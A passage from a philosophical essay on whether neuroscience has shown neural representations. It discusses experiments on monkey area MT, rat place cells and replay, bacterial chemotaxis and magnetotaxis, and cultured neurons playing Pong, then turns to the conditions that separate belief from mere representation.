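Pohl and colleagues allow for error. A person who knows little about trees may often mistake other trees for beeches, and the resulting brain state will have low sensitivity to species, but it may still be more sensitive to species than to any other feature. This account does not work for the frog, whose neural response is more sensitive to a rival feature. Pohl and colleagues say they are describing how neuroscientists study representations, not what a representation is, so this is a limit of their framework rather than a fault in it.

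### Stimulating area MT

Ronald Dubner and Semir Zeki reported in 1971 that most neurons in area MT, a region of the monkey's visual cortex, respond best to motion in one direction. An experimenter can therefore predict the direction of motion from their firing, but the monkey's brain might not use that firing.

In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome tested whether stimulating neurons in the visual area MT changes how monkeys judge motion. Rhesus monkeys watched a display of moving dots and reported the direction of motion with an eye movement. On some trials the experimenters passed a weak electric current through an electrode in MT, which excited a cluster of neurons that responded most strongly to the same direction of motion. The monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction, even though the current did not change the display.

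Other experiments support the same interpretation. Chemical damage to MT impairs monkeys' perception of motion in particular, and disrupting the corresponding area in humans with magnetic stimulation has the same effect. In another study, monkeys watched a flat image of a rotating transparent cylinder, which seems to turn first one way and then the other although the image stays the same. Activity in MT predicted which direction the monkeys would report.

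Stimulating another area, LIP, changed how quickly a monkey reported a particular direction. Pohl and colleagues conclude that MT represents the direction of motion, while LIP represents how strong the evidence is for a direction.

These results show that activity in MT is not a by-product of seeing motion, but they don't yet show that the activity has content. The firing pin of a gun, Facchin's example of a receptor that represents nothing, would pass the same tests. Pushing it fires the gun without anyone touching the trigger, and its position is sensitive to the trigger, specific to it, and unaffected by the colour of the handle.

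### Stimulating place cells

The hippocampus provides stronger evidence, because an animal can respond to a place in many different ways. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered place cells there in 1971. Experimenters can work out where a rat is from the firing of a group of these cells. The firing doesn't depend on any one sight, smell or sound, though it does depend on the rat having something to see. Some cells fire according to the rat's position in the room, and others according to its position relative to a landmark or a reward.

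In 2020 Robinson and colleagues directly activated place cells that responded either where the animals had received a reward or where they had started. When they activated the cells for one location, the animals behaved in the way that suited that location, although they were somewhere else.

Place cells sometimes fire spontaneously during sleep. In a 2015 experiment, whenever a chosen cell did so, de Lavilléon and colleagues stimulated nerve fibres to produce a rewarding effect. After waking, the animals headed for the place where that cell normally fires.

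This second result is hard to explain if the cell is only a link between a place and a response. The sleeping animal was neither at the place nor moving towards it. A stronger connection between the cell and some movement would not easily explain the result either, because the movement needed to reach the place depends on where in the room the animal wakes up. The reward seems to have become associated with the place itself, through a cell that fires there.

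### Activity about somewhere else

Place cells also fire in patterns that have little to do with an animal's current location. While a rat pauses or sleeps, its place cells often fire in the same order as they would if it were running a route, but many times faster. Neuroscientists call this *replay*. Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported in 2013 that, just before a rat set off for a remembered goal, these sequences tended to trace the route it then took.

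Replay meets the demand for decoupling, because the rat is not sensing the replayed places at the time. This does not show that the rat uses replay, since a sequence that matches its coming route might be an effect of a decision already made elsewhere in the brain. Disrupting the activity is a better test. In a 2012 experiment, Jadhav and colleagues interrupted the bursts of hippocampal activity in which replay occurs while rats worked in a W-shaped maze. The rats did worse on trips that required them to remember which arm they had visited last.

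Lai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a rat can voluntarily produce hippocampal activity that corresponds to a particular location. They placed rats in a virtual arena, trained a computer to identify the location from this activity, and then let the activity control the display. In one task, the rat moved to a goal by producing the activity that corresponded to the goal's location. In another, it stayed where it was and moved an object to the goal in the same way. The goals changed, so the rats could not succeed by repeating one rewarded pattern.

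In this experiment, the rat had to produce a particular pattern of brain activity because of where the goal was, while the rat itself was somewhere else. Some process in its brain must therefore select these patterns by the places they correspond to, which is very much what one would expect if they represent places. The computer's success in decoding the activity does not show that anything in the rat's brain uses it that way, because the experimenters programmed the computer on the assumption that the activity corresponds to places.

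The scores from the apple example do not capture this evidence, which may even lower them. Whenever a rat in one corner produces the activity associated with another corner, the activity becomes a less reliable guide to the rat's location, and its measured sensitivity to location falls. Pohl and colleagues restrict their framework to states that carry information about how the world was, is or will be, and set aside imagining, hypothetical reasoning and goals.

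### Has anyone observed a representation?

In *Neural Representations Observed*, Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini argue that neuroscientists now observe and manipulate neural representations, rather than merely positing them to explain behaviour. For a sensory signal to count as a representation, it must carry information about something outside the system, similar signals must correspond systematically to similar external states, and the system must use the signal to guide behaviour. For a motor signal to count, it must correlate with a future state of the body or surroundings, similar signals must go with similar outcomes, and the signal must cause the movements that produce the outcome. Thomson and Piccinini think experimenters have shown many times, by independent methods, that neural signals meet these criteria.

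Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, answers that nobody has observed a representation in a sense that would settle the debate. Some of the evidence comes from brain scans, which measure blood oxygen. Researchers infer neural activity from it using statistics and assumptions about how the brain divides up a task. Electrodes are more direct, since they measure the voltage changes of a single cell. But someone who sees a cell fire doesn't see that the firing represents anything. To conclude that it does, they must apply criteria like Thomson and Piccinini's, which are a theory of representation. Drayson compares the inference with detecting rain by looking at puddles.

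Drayson then considers manipulation as evidence for representations. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that experimenters can believe in electrons without trusting any particular theory of them. They spray electrons onto a niobium ball to change its charge, and "if you can spray them, they are real". Bence Nanay has applied this idea to the representations that control our movements, citing experiments in which changing an object's size or position alters how people reach for it. Drayson objects that the researchers in such experiments manipulate the object and only infer that a representation changed.

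Salzman's stimulation experiment avoids that objection because the experimenters acted on the neurons themselves. Drayson grants that it may justify realism about certain neural properties. However, someone who rejects representations can accept that the current excited the cells and shifted the reports, while denying that the cells had any content. To know that the stimulation changed a *representation* of motion, we again need a theory, this time of how firing stands for direction. Drayson cites a suggestion from Cao that could guide such a theory. On this suggestion, a neural state is usable as a representation to the degree that changes in some property of the state match changes in the content that shows up in behaviour.

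Drayson is right that the experiments do not make theory unnecessary, but this does little to weaken the realist's case. She concludes that the experiments support representations in the ordinary way, by supporting a theory that posits them. The case then depends on whether a theory with content explains the results better than one without it.

Facchin's objection is more damaging if it succeeds, because he accepts that one could look for representations in the brain and says that nobody has found any. In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, he tests neural activity against the four conditions for structural representation, which he thinks is the only kind that fits the claim that representations are working parts of neural mechanisms. He gives the requirement of structural similarity a strict form:

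1. Each part of the vehicle corresponds to exactly one part of the target.
2. One relation among the vehicle's parts corresponds to one relation among the target's parts throughout.

A structural representation, like a map, must use different parts for different things, so one dot can't stand for both Paris and Rome. It must also show the same relation in the same way throughout, so it can't show some distances by length and others by colour. Facchin argues that individual neurons, maps on the surface of the cortex, and patterns across whole populations of neurons all fail to meet these requirements, so no one has observed a structural representation in the brain at any scale.

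Neighbouring place cells in the hippocampus do not usually respond to neighbouring places, and in a large room one cell may fire in several places, which breaks the first rule. A defender can answer the first point by choosing another relation, as Shea does when he relies on which cells tend to be active together. A defender can answer the second by noting that Facchin himself says similarity can be better or worse, and that an animal is more likely to succeed the better its map is. If so, a map in which a few cells each fire in two places would be poor but would still represent. This reply is weaker if most of the cells fire in several places.

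### Causal mediators

In *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, a response to an earlier version of Pohl and colleagues' framework, John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that the findings neuroscientists usually offer as evidence for neural representation are not evidence for it. They think explanations in terms of causal mediators predict and explain as much as explanations in terms of representations. A *causal mediator* is a state through which one thing affects another, as the firing pin is between the trigger and the shot.

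A causal account seems to be enough to explain the MT experiment. Motion affects the cells, the cells affect the eye movement, and exciting the cells has some of the effect that motion would have had. This account predicts the shift in the monkeys' reports without any reference to content.

One answer is that the idea of representation helps scientists choose which causes to study. A long chain of causes, including light and activity in the retina, connects a face to a cell that responds to faces. According to *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024), researchers need to call the cell's activity a representation of the face to justify focusing on the face rather than the causes in between. But invariance seems to justify this focus without assuming that the activity has content. If the cell's activity stays the same when the light and viewing angle change, but changes when the face does,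 the face is the cause worth mentioning.

Others doubt that the two kinds of explanation compete. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, describes neural activity as a mediating state that gives later systems information about the environment, and defends a role for content in explanation. On this view, a representation is a special kind of mediator, and Krakauer and Ramsey would have to show that neural activity lacks whatever makes it special. They ask for evidence about how later computations use a state, and the experiments on replay and place cells come closer to providing it than the experiments on MT do.

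Krakauer and Ramsey do accept cognitive representations at higher levels of analysis. This position is consistent, just as a chess program can have a plan although no transistor in the computer has one. It is harder to maintain for whole populations of place cells, because if a rat's plan to reach a goal is a cognitive representation, something in the rat must carry it, and activity across the hippocampus is a natural candidate. But they claim that nobody has given compelling evidence for a neural representation, which leaves open that someone might.

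### Inferring what nobody has recorded

Behaviour may provide evidence for representations even before anyone records from a neuron. According to Aizawa, in *The Evidence for Representations*, scientists often infer that something exists because it would explain their observations, which he calls *abduction*. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used abduction in their Nobel Prize-winning work on nerve impulses. They inferred unseen events in the cell membrane from measurements of electric current, long before anyone could record from a single ion channel.

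Edward Tolman argued in 1948 that rats learn a map of a maze and not just a series of turns. Rats that had explored a maze without reward, for instance, ran it about as well as trained rats once they found food there. Researchers discovered place cells in 1971 and then fitted the recordings to the map Tolman had already inferred. In Aizawa's view, the evidence for the map was never limited to the correlation between firing and place.

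The behaviourist B. F. Skinner objected that it is too easy to invent inner states with exactly the properties needed to explain behaviour. Tolman's maps are less open to this objection because they led people to expect something in the brain that they later found. But Krakauer and Ramsey can also infer unseen mediators to explain behaviour. Aizawa distinguishes abduction from *inference to the best explanation*, which includes a way of choosing among rival hypotheses. Abduction in his sense therefore does not tell us whether to prefer the map or the mediator. He also says that nobody has worked out how behavioural results and recordings should constrain each other.

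Sprevak and Fallon summarise the view of Daniel Burnston and Tomás Ryan, who think the debate went wrong because its participants assumed that single neurons encode information in their spikes. Burnston and Ryan take an animal's neural representations to be *latent structures* that govern how the whole organism responds. Such structures could take many physical forms, and how one neuron responds to a stimulus might be irrelevant.

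The proposal suits memory, because a brain can store something for years without any matching activity. *The cognitive neuroscience of memory representations* (Rugg and Renoult, 2025) likewise distinguishes active memory representations from latent ones. Experimenters can label the neurons that were active when an animal learned something and later switch them on with light (*optogenetics*), which lets them separate the storage of a memory from its retrieval. But Mace's doubts about which structure stores a memory remain.

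Burnston and Ryan's proposal also needs a restriction. A stiff knee lasts for years and governs how a whole animal moves, but it represents nothing. Presumably a latent structure must also reflect something the animal has learned or evolved to deal with. Spelling that out brings back the questions that teleosemantics tries to answer.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

If the mediator and representation hypotheses predicted the same result in every experiment, the dispute would be about words. Their predictions seem to differ when what an animal should do about a thing changes while the animal is away from it. The following design, which builds on those of Robinson and De Lavilléon, would use this difference to test between them.

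1. A rat learns that there is cheese in one corner of a large room. The experimenters identify the place cells that fire there.
2. They activate those cells while the rat is elsewhere, and check that it sets off for the corner.
3. In a different cage, the rat eats cheese and then falls ill. It does not visit the corner, and no one stimulates the cells.
4. Back in the room, the experimenters activate the cells again. On some trials they also block the usual path to the corner.

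If the cells are a link in a chain that leads from the corner to a fixed response, step 3 has not changed that link, so in step 4 the rat should set off by the old path as before. If the cells stand for the corner, their effect should depend on everything the rat has learned about what is there. A rat that no longer likes cheese should stay put, and one that still does should find a way around the barrier. The experimenters would also have to check that the cells did not replay the corner during the illness, since replay could have linked the cells to feeling sick.

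Applying Ward's test for commands to a sensory state would improve on Salzman's experiment. Monkeys could learn to report leftward motion by moving their eyes to the left in one task and by pressing a button on the right in another. If exciting the same cells in MT shifted both reports in the appropriate direction, the cells would do more than help move the eyes.

Someone could still describe the successful rat without the word "representation", by positing a mediator whose effects vary with what the rat has learned about the corner, where it is standing, and which paths are open. But that mediator would do what people posit a representation of the corner to do, and it would be very unlike a firing pin. The rat's success would apparently also meet Krakauer and Ramsey's demand for evidence of consumption. A rat that kept setting off for cheese it no longer wanted would be a harder result for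 a realist.

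## Bacteria and cultured neurons as test cases

The place-cell experiments were good evidence for representation because a rat can respond to the same place in many different ways. A bacterium has very few ways to respond to anything, and a layer of neurons in a dish has no body to act with. Bacteria have a very long history of natural selection but no neurons, while a culture has neurons but natural selection never favoured that particular network for doing anything. Theories of representation that rely on history should therefore classify these cases differently from theories that rely on what brains do.

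### A bacterium's short memory

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, swims in straight runs interrupted by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. It reaches attractants such as sugars by tumbling less often while their concentration is rising. It detects the rise over time as it swims, so it needs some trace of the concentration a moment earlier.

The trace is chemical. Receptors on the cell switch between an active and an inactive state, and active receptors make tumbling more likely. Attractant molecules push the receptors towards the inactive state. Enzymes then attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, which push the receptors back, but more slowly. Nakamura and Kobayashi (2020), in *A connection between bacterial chemotactic network and optimal filtering*, start from a standard model in which the share of active receptors is

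a = 1 / (1 + e^f), where f = N(log L − αm) + a constant.

L is the concentration of attractant, m is the level of methylation, and N and α are positive constants. N reflects how strongly neighbouring receptors act together. Methylation falls when the activity a is above its resting value and rises when a is below it, so at any steady concentration a returns to the same resting value.

Suppose that N is 6, the resting activity is 0.28, and the concentration rises by 10% and later drops back.

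| Moment | Concentration | Methylation fits a concentration of | Receptor activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | 100 | 100 | 0.28 |
| Just after the rise | 110 | 100 | 0.18 |
| After adapting | 110 | 110 | 0.28 |
| Just after the drop | 100 | 110 | 0.41 |

The concentration is the same in the first and last rows, but the cell tumbles more in the last because its methylation still fits the earlier, higher concentration. This is a modest kind of decoupling, since the methylation level corresponds to a concentration that is no longer there and affects what the cell does now. But the cell can use this trace only by combining it with a new reading, so it could not use it to plan a route.

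### The cell as an optimal filter

Nakamura and Kobayashi asked what an ideal observer would do with the same evidence. They imagined a cell that can only swim up or down a gradient, reverses at random, and gets noisy readings of the concentration. Let Z be the probability that the cell is heading down, given all the readings so far. It changes according to

dZ/dt = −R(Z − p) + K Z(1 − Z) dY/dt.

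Y is the noisy reading with its sign reversed, so it goes up when the concentration goes down. The first term pulls Z back towards p, the proportion of time the cell generally spends heading down, at a rate R that depends on how often the cell reverses. The second term revises Z using new readings. K should be large when the gradient is steep and the noise is low.

If we ignore the noise, a change of variables turns this equation into the model of the receptors, with receptor activity in place of Z and methylation in place of the observer's prediction. The result also implies how fast methylation should change at each level of activity, which biochemists had only been able to infer from measurements. The predicted curve fits the measured one well after Nakamura and Kobayashi adjust two parameters. One of them, p, comes out at about 0.28, as if the cell expected to be swimming up the gradient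 72% of the time.

The other parameter fits less well. It implies that R is about 0.034 per second, whereas measured tumbling rates require a value between 0.3 and 1. Nakamura and Kobayashi suggest that bacteria may swim differently in the wild, that N may be larger than 6, or that the network is optimal in its structure but not in its settings. A larger N would not close the gap by itself, since even an N of 20 would raise R only to about 0.11. Optimal filtering also concerns how well the cell uses its readings, not how accurate they are. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024) reports that the cells do not register every molecule that reaches them.

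Equations for inference also fitted a warm stone, so the equivalence alone does not show that the cell holds a probability. Unlike the stone, the cell has motors that use the receptors' activity, and natural selection presumably shaped its network because the network led earlier cells to food. We can also ask whether the cell takes account of reliability, as we did for the animal looking for its burrow in fog. If the cell does, N, which plays the part of K, should change with the noise. If N doesn't, the cell is like the animal that always moves two thirds of the way towards its reading. N does seem to differ between cells and to vary over time within one cell, but that doesn't settle whether it changes with the noise.

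### Magnets in the wrong hemisphere

Some aquatic bacteria contain *magnetosomes*, chains of magnetic crystals that turn the cell like a compass needle. As Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (1981) explained, the earth's magnetic field lines are inclined, so swimming along them takes the bacteria down to the mud, where there is little oxygen. The bacteria swim north in the northern hemisphere and south in the southern hemisphere. If someone takes a northern bacterium south of the equator, its magnets lead it up into oxygen-rich water, which can kill it.

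Dretske introduced this example to philosophers in 1986. Theories of representation differ on what, if anything, the transplanted bacterium gets wrong. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* contrast two of them. On Millikan's theory, the magnets' job is to lead the bacterium away from oxygen, so their alignment means roughly that oxygen-free water lies this way, which is false in the southern hemisphere. On a theory based on what causes the alignment, it means only that magnetic north lies this way. That is true in both hemispheres, so the bacterium's representation is accurate even though following it is fatal. A bar magnet held near the water could make this second content false too, though it would still be true that the local field points this way.

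Not all real bacteria fit the example. In 2006 researchers reported bacteria in a New England pond that swim towards magnetic south, which leads upwards in the northern hemisphere. This makes it less certain what the magnets are for, and therefore what they represent on any theory that bases representation on function.

On some theories, *E. coli* is a better candidate for representation than the magnetotactic bacterium. On Millikan's theory, its motors consume the signal from its receptors, and high receptor activity means something like *worse this way*. *E. coli* arguably also meets Shea's requirement of robust outcomes, because methylation cancels out the background level and lets the cell climb gradients at very different concentrations. The magnetotactic bacterium, as the example describes it, has one cue and one response, so it probably doesn't meet this requirement.

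Ramsey would class the receptors and the magnets as relays. Burge, who looks for perceptual constancy, would also exclude both bacteria. On Egan's view, the filter equations could belong to the theory of how *E. coli* works and would give the receptors' activity a mathematical content, a number between 0 and 1, while "heading away from food" would be a gloss on the theory.

### Too many representers?

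Many philosophers think that a theory must be wrong if it finds representations in bacteria. de Sá Pereira, for example, agrees with Burge that Dretske's theory trivialises the notion of content by applying it to bacteria and protozoa. Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, reconstructs the argument that Burge and Rescorla give about magnetotactic bacteria:

1. A state is a representation only if calling it one helps to explain something.
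2. Biochemistry, correlations and biological functions completely explain what the bacterium does.
3. If so, calling its state a representation explains nothing.
4. So the state is not a representation.

Artiga rejects step 3. According to teleosemantics, being a representation consists in having certain functions and relations. If that is right, an explanation in terms of functions doesn't compete with one in terms of content, just as explaining a flood by the movement of H₂O doesn't compete with explaining it by the movement of water. The argument therefore assumes that teleosemantics is false. This is a good reply, but it gives no reason to believe that teleosemantics is true.

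Another response is to make teleosemantics stricter. Kim Sterelny, followed by Peter Schulte, holds that a state represents something in the world only if a variety of cues can lead the animal to respond to it. Artiga illustrates this with ants and the piping plover, a shorebird. Ants carry dead nestmates away when they detect certain chemicals. When experimenters put extracts of dead ants on living pupae, workers carried 90% of the pupae to the refuse pile. The piping plover draws predators away from its nest with a display that it adjusts to the intruder's distance, line of approach and level of threat. We need only mention the chemicals to explain the ants' behaviour, but we have to mention the danger to explain what the plover does across all these cases. On this proposal, plovers have representations but magnetotactic bacteria do not.

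In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga answers that varied cues make an animal more reliable but do not make content explanatory. Different species of ant recognise corpses by different chemicals, and then bury, scatter or eat them. We can group these mechanisms only by describing them all as detecting dead nestmates. Male moths fly to pheromone traps that contain no female, so nothing present at the trap explains why they go there.

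A critic could say, without mentioning content, that the moth's detector is *for* finding females and that the trap makes it fail. Artiga thinks this already explains the case in terms of content. Schulte (2019), in *Challenging Liberal Representationalism*, replies that Artiga has answered the exclusion argument but not the real explanatory challenge. To meet it, a liberal representationalist presumably has to name something that we understand better once we ascribe content.

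Artiga says that ascribing content should guide research. *E. coli* may supply an example, since Nakamura and Kobayashi predicted the shape of the methylation curve by treating receptor activity as an estimate of where the cell was heading. Richmond would answer that treating the cell as an estimator can produce a good model whether or not the cell is one.

Millikan accepts detectors as representations "in the way zero is a number", as a limiting case. Artiga thinks detectors represent as genuinely as beliefs do. Millikan's view seems right for the magnetotactic bacterium, whose magnets only turn it. *E. coli* goes slightly beyond the limiting case, because its response depends on the recent past as well as the present.

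### Neurons that play Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system of brain cells grown on chips with about 26,000 electrodes and connected to a simulation of the arcade game Pong. Some chips held about 800,000 cells from the cortex of mouse embryos, and others held up to a million human cells grown from stem cells.

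The ball's position relative to the paddle determined which of eight electrodes pulsed, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 a second as the ball approached. Software counted the cells' spikes in two other sets of areas and moved the paddle up when one set was more active and down when the other was.

After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together, 100 times a second, for a tenth of a second. After a miss, they pulsed at random places and times for four seconds, and after a pause the ball set off in a random direction. This rule came from the free energy principle. If neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, they should learn to hit the ball.

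Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen in 399 sessions. Average rallies grew longer in the mouse and human cultures but not in the controls, which were chips with liquid and no cells, cultures that moved the paddle without receiving stimulation, and simulated paddles that moved at random. Kidney cells, which do not fire, did not improve either.

The improvement was 6.2 times its standard error for the mouse cells (101 sessions) and 10.4 times for the human cells (138 sessions). Dividing each figure by the square root of the number of sessions gives the improvement relative to its standard deviation across sessions, about 0.6 for mouse cells and 0.9 for human cells. These effects are sizeable, but the level of play was low, since Kagan and colleagues counted anything over three hits in a row as a long rally.

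Some details make the results less impressive. The human cultures started out worse than the controls, so part of their improvement was catching up. By the end, the mouse cultures missed the first serve about as often as the chips with no cells. The 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures, and sessions with the same culture are probably alike, so the reported certainty may be too high.

Another experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual pulses, others received silence instead, and for a third group the ball bounced on after a miss. Only the cultures that received pulses improved during a session. Later in the session, the cultures that received silence did better than those for which the ball bounced on. Improvement did not reliably carry over from day to day, and the cultures seemed to relearn the game each time.

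Kagan and colleagues call their conclusions about feedback tentative, because the conditions also differed in the stimulation the cells received, and stimulation alone changes neurons. A stricter control would give one culture the pulses generated during another culture's game, so that the pulses did not depend on the receiving culture's own hits and misses.

Ash Robbins and colleagues came closer to this control with *organoids*, small three-dimensional tissues grown from stem cells. Nestor and Wilson (2025), in *Assessing the Utility of Organoid Intelligence*, note that human brain organoids have expanded research into development and disease. Robbins and colleagues tested whether the activity of mouse organoids could keep a simulated pole upright on a moving cart. Most organoids did better when an algorithm chose the training pulses based on earlier results than when the pulses were random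 or absent, so pulses alone don't explain the improvement. But the algorithm was also learning, which accounts for some of the improvement.

### "Sentience" and "beliefs" in a dish

Kagan and colleagues defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They also wrote that, according to the theory behind the experiment, the cultures hold "beliefs" about the state of the world. In a letter to the journal, Fuat Balci and colleagues accused the team of overselling the work with unsupported terms, leaving out earlier research, and encouraging ethical debates based on misunderstanding.

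Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, answered that they had meant the terms to be deflationary and had used "surprise" and "belief" in their technical senses from the free energy principle. They admitted leaving out some earlier research and proposed that papers include glossaries.

This answers the complaint about the words but not the factual question of whether a culture has beliefs in the technical sense. It does only if something in it encodes a posterior, and Kalburge and Lengyel showed with trained artificial networks that good performance is not enough to establish that. Kagan and colleagues did not look for a posterior. They measured the entropy of the cells' firing as a stand-in for average surprise and found that it was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random pulses.

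The entropy of the cultures' firing rose even more when a miss led to silence, yet they learned less from silence than from random pulses. If they were learning to avoid high entropy in their own firing, they should have learned more from silence. Kagan and colleagues reply that the unpredictability of the input is what matters, and they describe their results as supportive but not conclusive.

Takuya Isomura and colleagues have tested the theory more directly. When two people talk at once in a room with several microphones, each microphone picks up a different mixture of their voices. Recovering the separate voices from the recordings alone is an example of *blind source separation*. In an experiment published in 2023, Isomura's team mixed two hidden signals and delivered the mixtures to cultured rat neurons through electrodes. With repeated stimulation, some neurons came to respond mainly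 to one signal and some to the other. The team also predicted how the connections between the neurons would change. Drugs that made the network more or less excitable disrupted the separation, which the team interpreted as a change in the culture's prior beliefs.

Such drugs would probably disrupt selective responses on other theories too, so the predictions about connections are better evidence. The neurons' selectivity is impressive because they responded to a source that no single electrode carried by itself. But the cultures had no use for the sources they had separated. With no consumer to use them, the neurons' responses are at best receptors for hidden causes.

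### Who supplies the ball?

DishBrain did have an output, but people decided what that output did. *Playing Brains* points out that the team defined the sensory area and the motor region in advance. The team could have used the same pulses to signal a car's position in its lane, and the cells would have behaved the same way. On this view, the cells' activity is about a ball only in the way that the vending machine's state is about quarters, which depends on what the machine's owners want.

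That does not follow, because the origin of a correlation does not determine what the cells do with it. Once the software was running, the pulses varied with the ball's position in the simulation. If some process led the cultures to keep hitting the ball by using that correlation, a theory such as Shea's could assign content to their activity, regardless of who set the correlation up.

Learning is the only plausible candidate for that process, because no ancestor of the culture played Pong, and a selected-effect function would need an ancestor that did. If random pulses weaken the connections that led to a miss, and predictable pulses preserve those that led to a hit, then some connections persist because they produce hits. This is close to what Dretske requires. But the improvement did not last, so any function the connections acquired may have lasted no longer than the session.

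Persistence alone is too common to show that a system represents anything. Sand scattered on a vibrating metal plate collects along the lines where the plate is still, because the vibration moves the grains everywhere else. The grains stay there, but staying there is not their function. To test whether a culture of neurons does more than this, experimenters could swap two of the sensory electrodes in the middle of a session. If the culture went back to hitting the ball by firing differently, it would have reached the same outcome by a new route.

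Timothy Schroeder's theory attributes functions to systems that regulate themselves, even if they have no history of selection. Hundertmark (2023) explains in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* that such a system must carry information that it has reached its goal, feed the results of its actions back into itself, and use them to get closer to the goal. The culture and the computer together may meet these conditions, but the culture by itself does not, because only the software detects a hit.

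Hundertmark objects that functions of this kind disappear too easily. An animal's visual system can't correct its states in the dark, so on Schroeder's theory those states would lose their content whenever it got dark. Schroeder could reply that what matters is how the system would behave in standard conditions, but then history or design has to determine which conditions are standard.

Natural selection can determine what an animal's internal states are about. When someone switches off the DishBrain software, Schroeder has to say either that the cells' activity immediately stops being about a ball, or that it is still about one because the experimenters designed the system to work with the software on. In the second case, the content comes from the experimenters after all.

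## From representation to belief

Scientists describe retinal cells as representing light even when you set them off by pressing on your closed eyes, but you don't believe there is any light. So part of you can represent something you don't believe, and belief must require more than representation. Philosophers have proposed several conditions for belief, and a state can meet some but not others.

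### Being true or false

A belief is true or false. Your belief that there is food in the fridge is true if there is some and false if there isn't. Not every representation is true or false. The premotor state that Ward takes to represent grasping is a command, and it is not false if the monkey drops the object. Defenders of the free energy principle concede that its "beliefs" have no truth conditions either.

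Donald Davidson thought that animals have no beliefs. Peter Carruthers sets out the argument in *On being Simple Minded*. When we state what someone believes, we use our own concepts. If we say that an ape believes that the mound contains termites, we imply that she has the concept of a termite, but she may not even distinguish termites from ants. Davidson concluded that she has no belief. Carruthers replies that Einstein still had his thoughts, even if nobody else could have thought some of them. We can say of the termites in the mound that the ape believes they are there, without claiming to know how she thinks of them. That seems enough for her belief to be true or false, because she will be wrong if the termites have gone.

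### Free use in inference and action

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gave the name *subdoxastic* to states that help cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. One of his examples comes from the vision scientist Bela Julesz, who showed people two identical patterns of random dots, one to each eye, and they saw no depth. When he shifted a patch of dots sideways in one pattern, people believed that the patch looked nearer or further away than the rest, but they couldn't say why. Something in their visual systems had presumably registered the shift.

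Stich gives two reasons for denying that this state is a belief. People cannot become aware of it, and it is isolated from nearly everything else they think. It leads only to beliefs about depth and perhaps a few other visual matters, but a scientist who learns from an instrument that the dots have shifted can combine that belief with almost any other. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" for this reason.

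He makes the same point about grammar. Suppose your brain stores a certain rule of English, and you come to believe that if English has this rule, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule is not available to your reasoning. A linguist who believes that English has the rule will draw the conclusion at once.

People may be able to become aware of information that is isolated from their other beliefs. The psychologist Eckhard Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but generally could not say what was different. Some might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. Stich still doubts that they already believed the pupils were larger, since the information did not combine with their other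 beliefs.

The philosopher Declan Smithies imagines the opposite case in a Brains Blog post, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*. You consciously judge that a rule of grammar holds, but never draw the conclusion about Chomsky. We are inclined to say that you believe the rule but have failed to think it through. This favours Smithies's view that access to consciousness is what separates beliefs from subdoxastic states. However, nobody knows how to test a toad for conscious access, whereas we can test for isolation by watching what an animal does with what it has learned.

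Rats do well on such tests. In one experiment that Carruthers describes, rats found food in both a small dark room and a large white room of a maze. The next day, somewhere else, they got food in a different white room and a shock in a different dark one. Back in the maze, they went straight to the white room, combining what they had learned in the two places. By contrast, as far as anyone has shown, the toad's prey detectors only help it catch prey.

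Even rats do not connect everything they have learned. A rat that falls ill after eating a certain food will stop pressing the lever that delivers it only if the rat has tasted the food again since the illness. The rat in the proposed experiment with cheese and place cells would therefore need to taste the cheese again before returning to the room. Otherwise it might head for the corner regardless of what its place cells represent.

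### Sensitivity to evidence

Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, defends the orthodox view that believing something requires the capacity to revise that belief rationally in response to evidence. The spots of light you see when you press on your eyes fail this condition, because they remain even when you know there is no light.

Chimpanzees seem to meet it. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) reports that chimpanzees kept their first belief about where a reward was when the evidence for an alternative was weaker, and changed their minds when it was stronger. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes a more demanding test. The chimpanzees heard something bouncing in a box and presumably took it for an apple. When the experimenter pulled out a stone, they switched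 to the other box, although it had looked unpromising until then.

The test with the stone is good evidence because it took away the animals' reason for preferring the first box without giving them a new reason to prefer the other. An amoeba that follows chemicals towards food also responds to evidence in some sense, but nothing suggests that it could discount a signal after learning that the signal was misleading.

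The standard for belief should not be too high, since people often cling to beliefs despite the evidence. Flores requires only a capacity to revise them. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that the states we can put into words are less sensitive to evidence, and less well connected with one another, than philosophers tend to suppose, while other states do better than expected. If so, these conditions separate beliefs from other states only by degree.

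### Combining concepts

The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the *generality constraint*, which requires thinkers to be able to recombine the concepts that make up their thoughts. Anyone who can think of a slow fly and a fast heron, for example, must also be able to think of a fast fly and a slow heron. People clearly meet this constraint, while the toad's prey detectors show little sign of meeting it. Their firing can indicate prey in one place or another, but nobody has shown that a toad can combine the part of this signal about prey with anything except a place.

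Carruthers thinks that honeybees have beliefs made of parts. A bee that has learned that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive can use the information in two ways:

- It is at the hive and wants nectar, so it flies 200 metres north.
- It is at the nectar and wants to return to the hive, so it flies 200 metres south.

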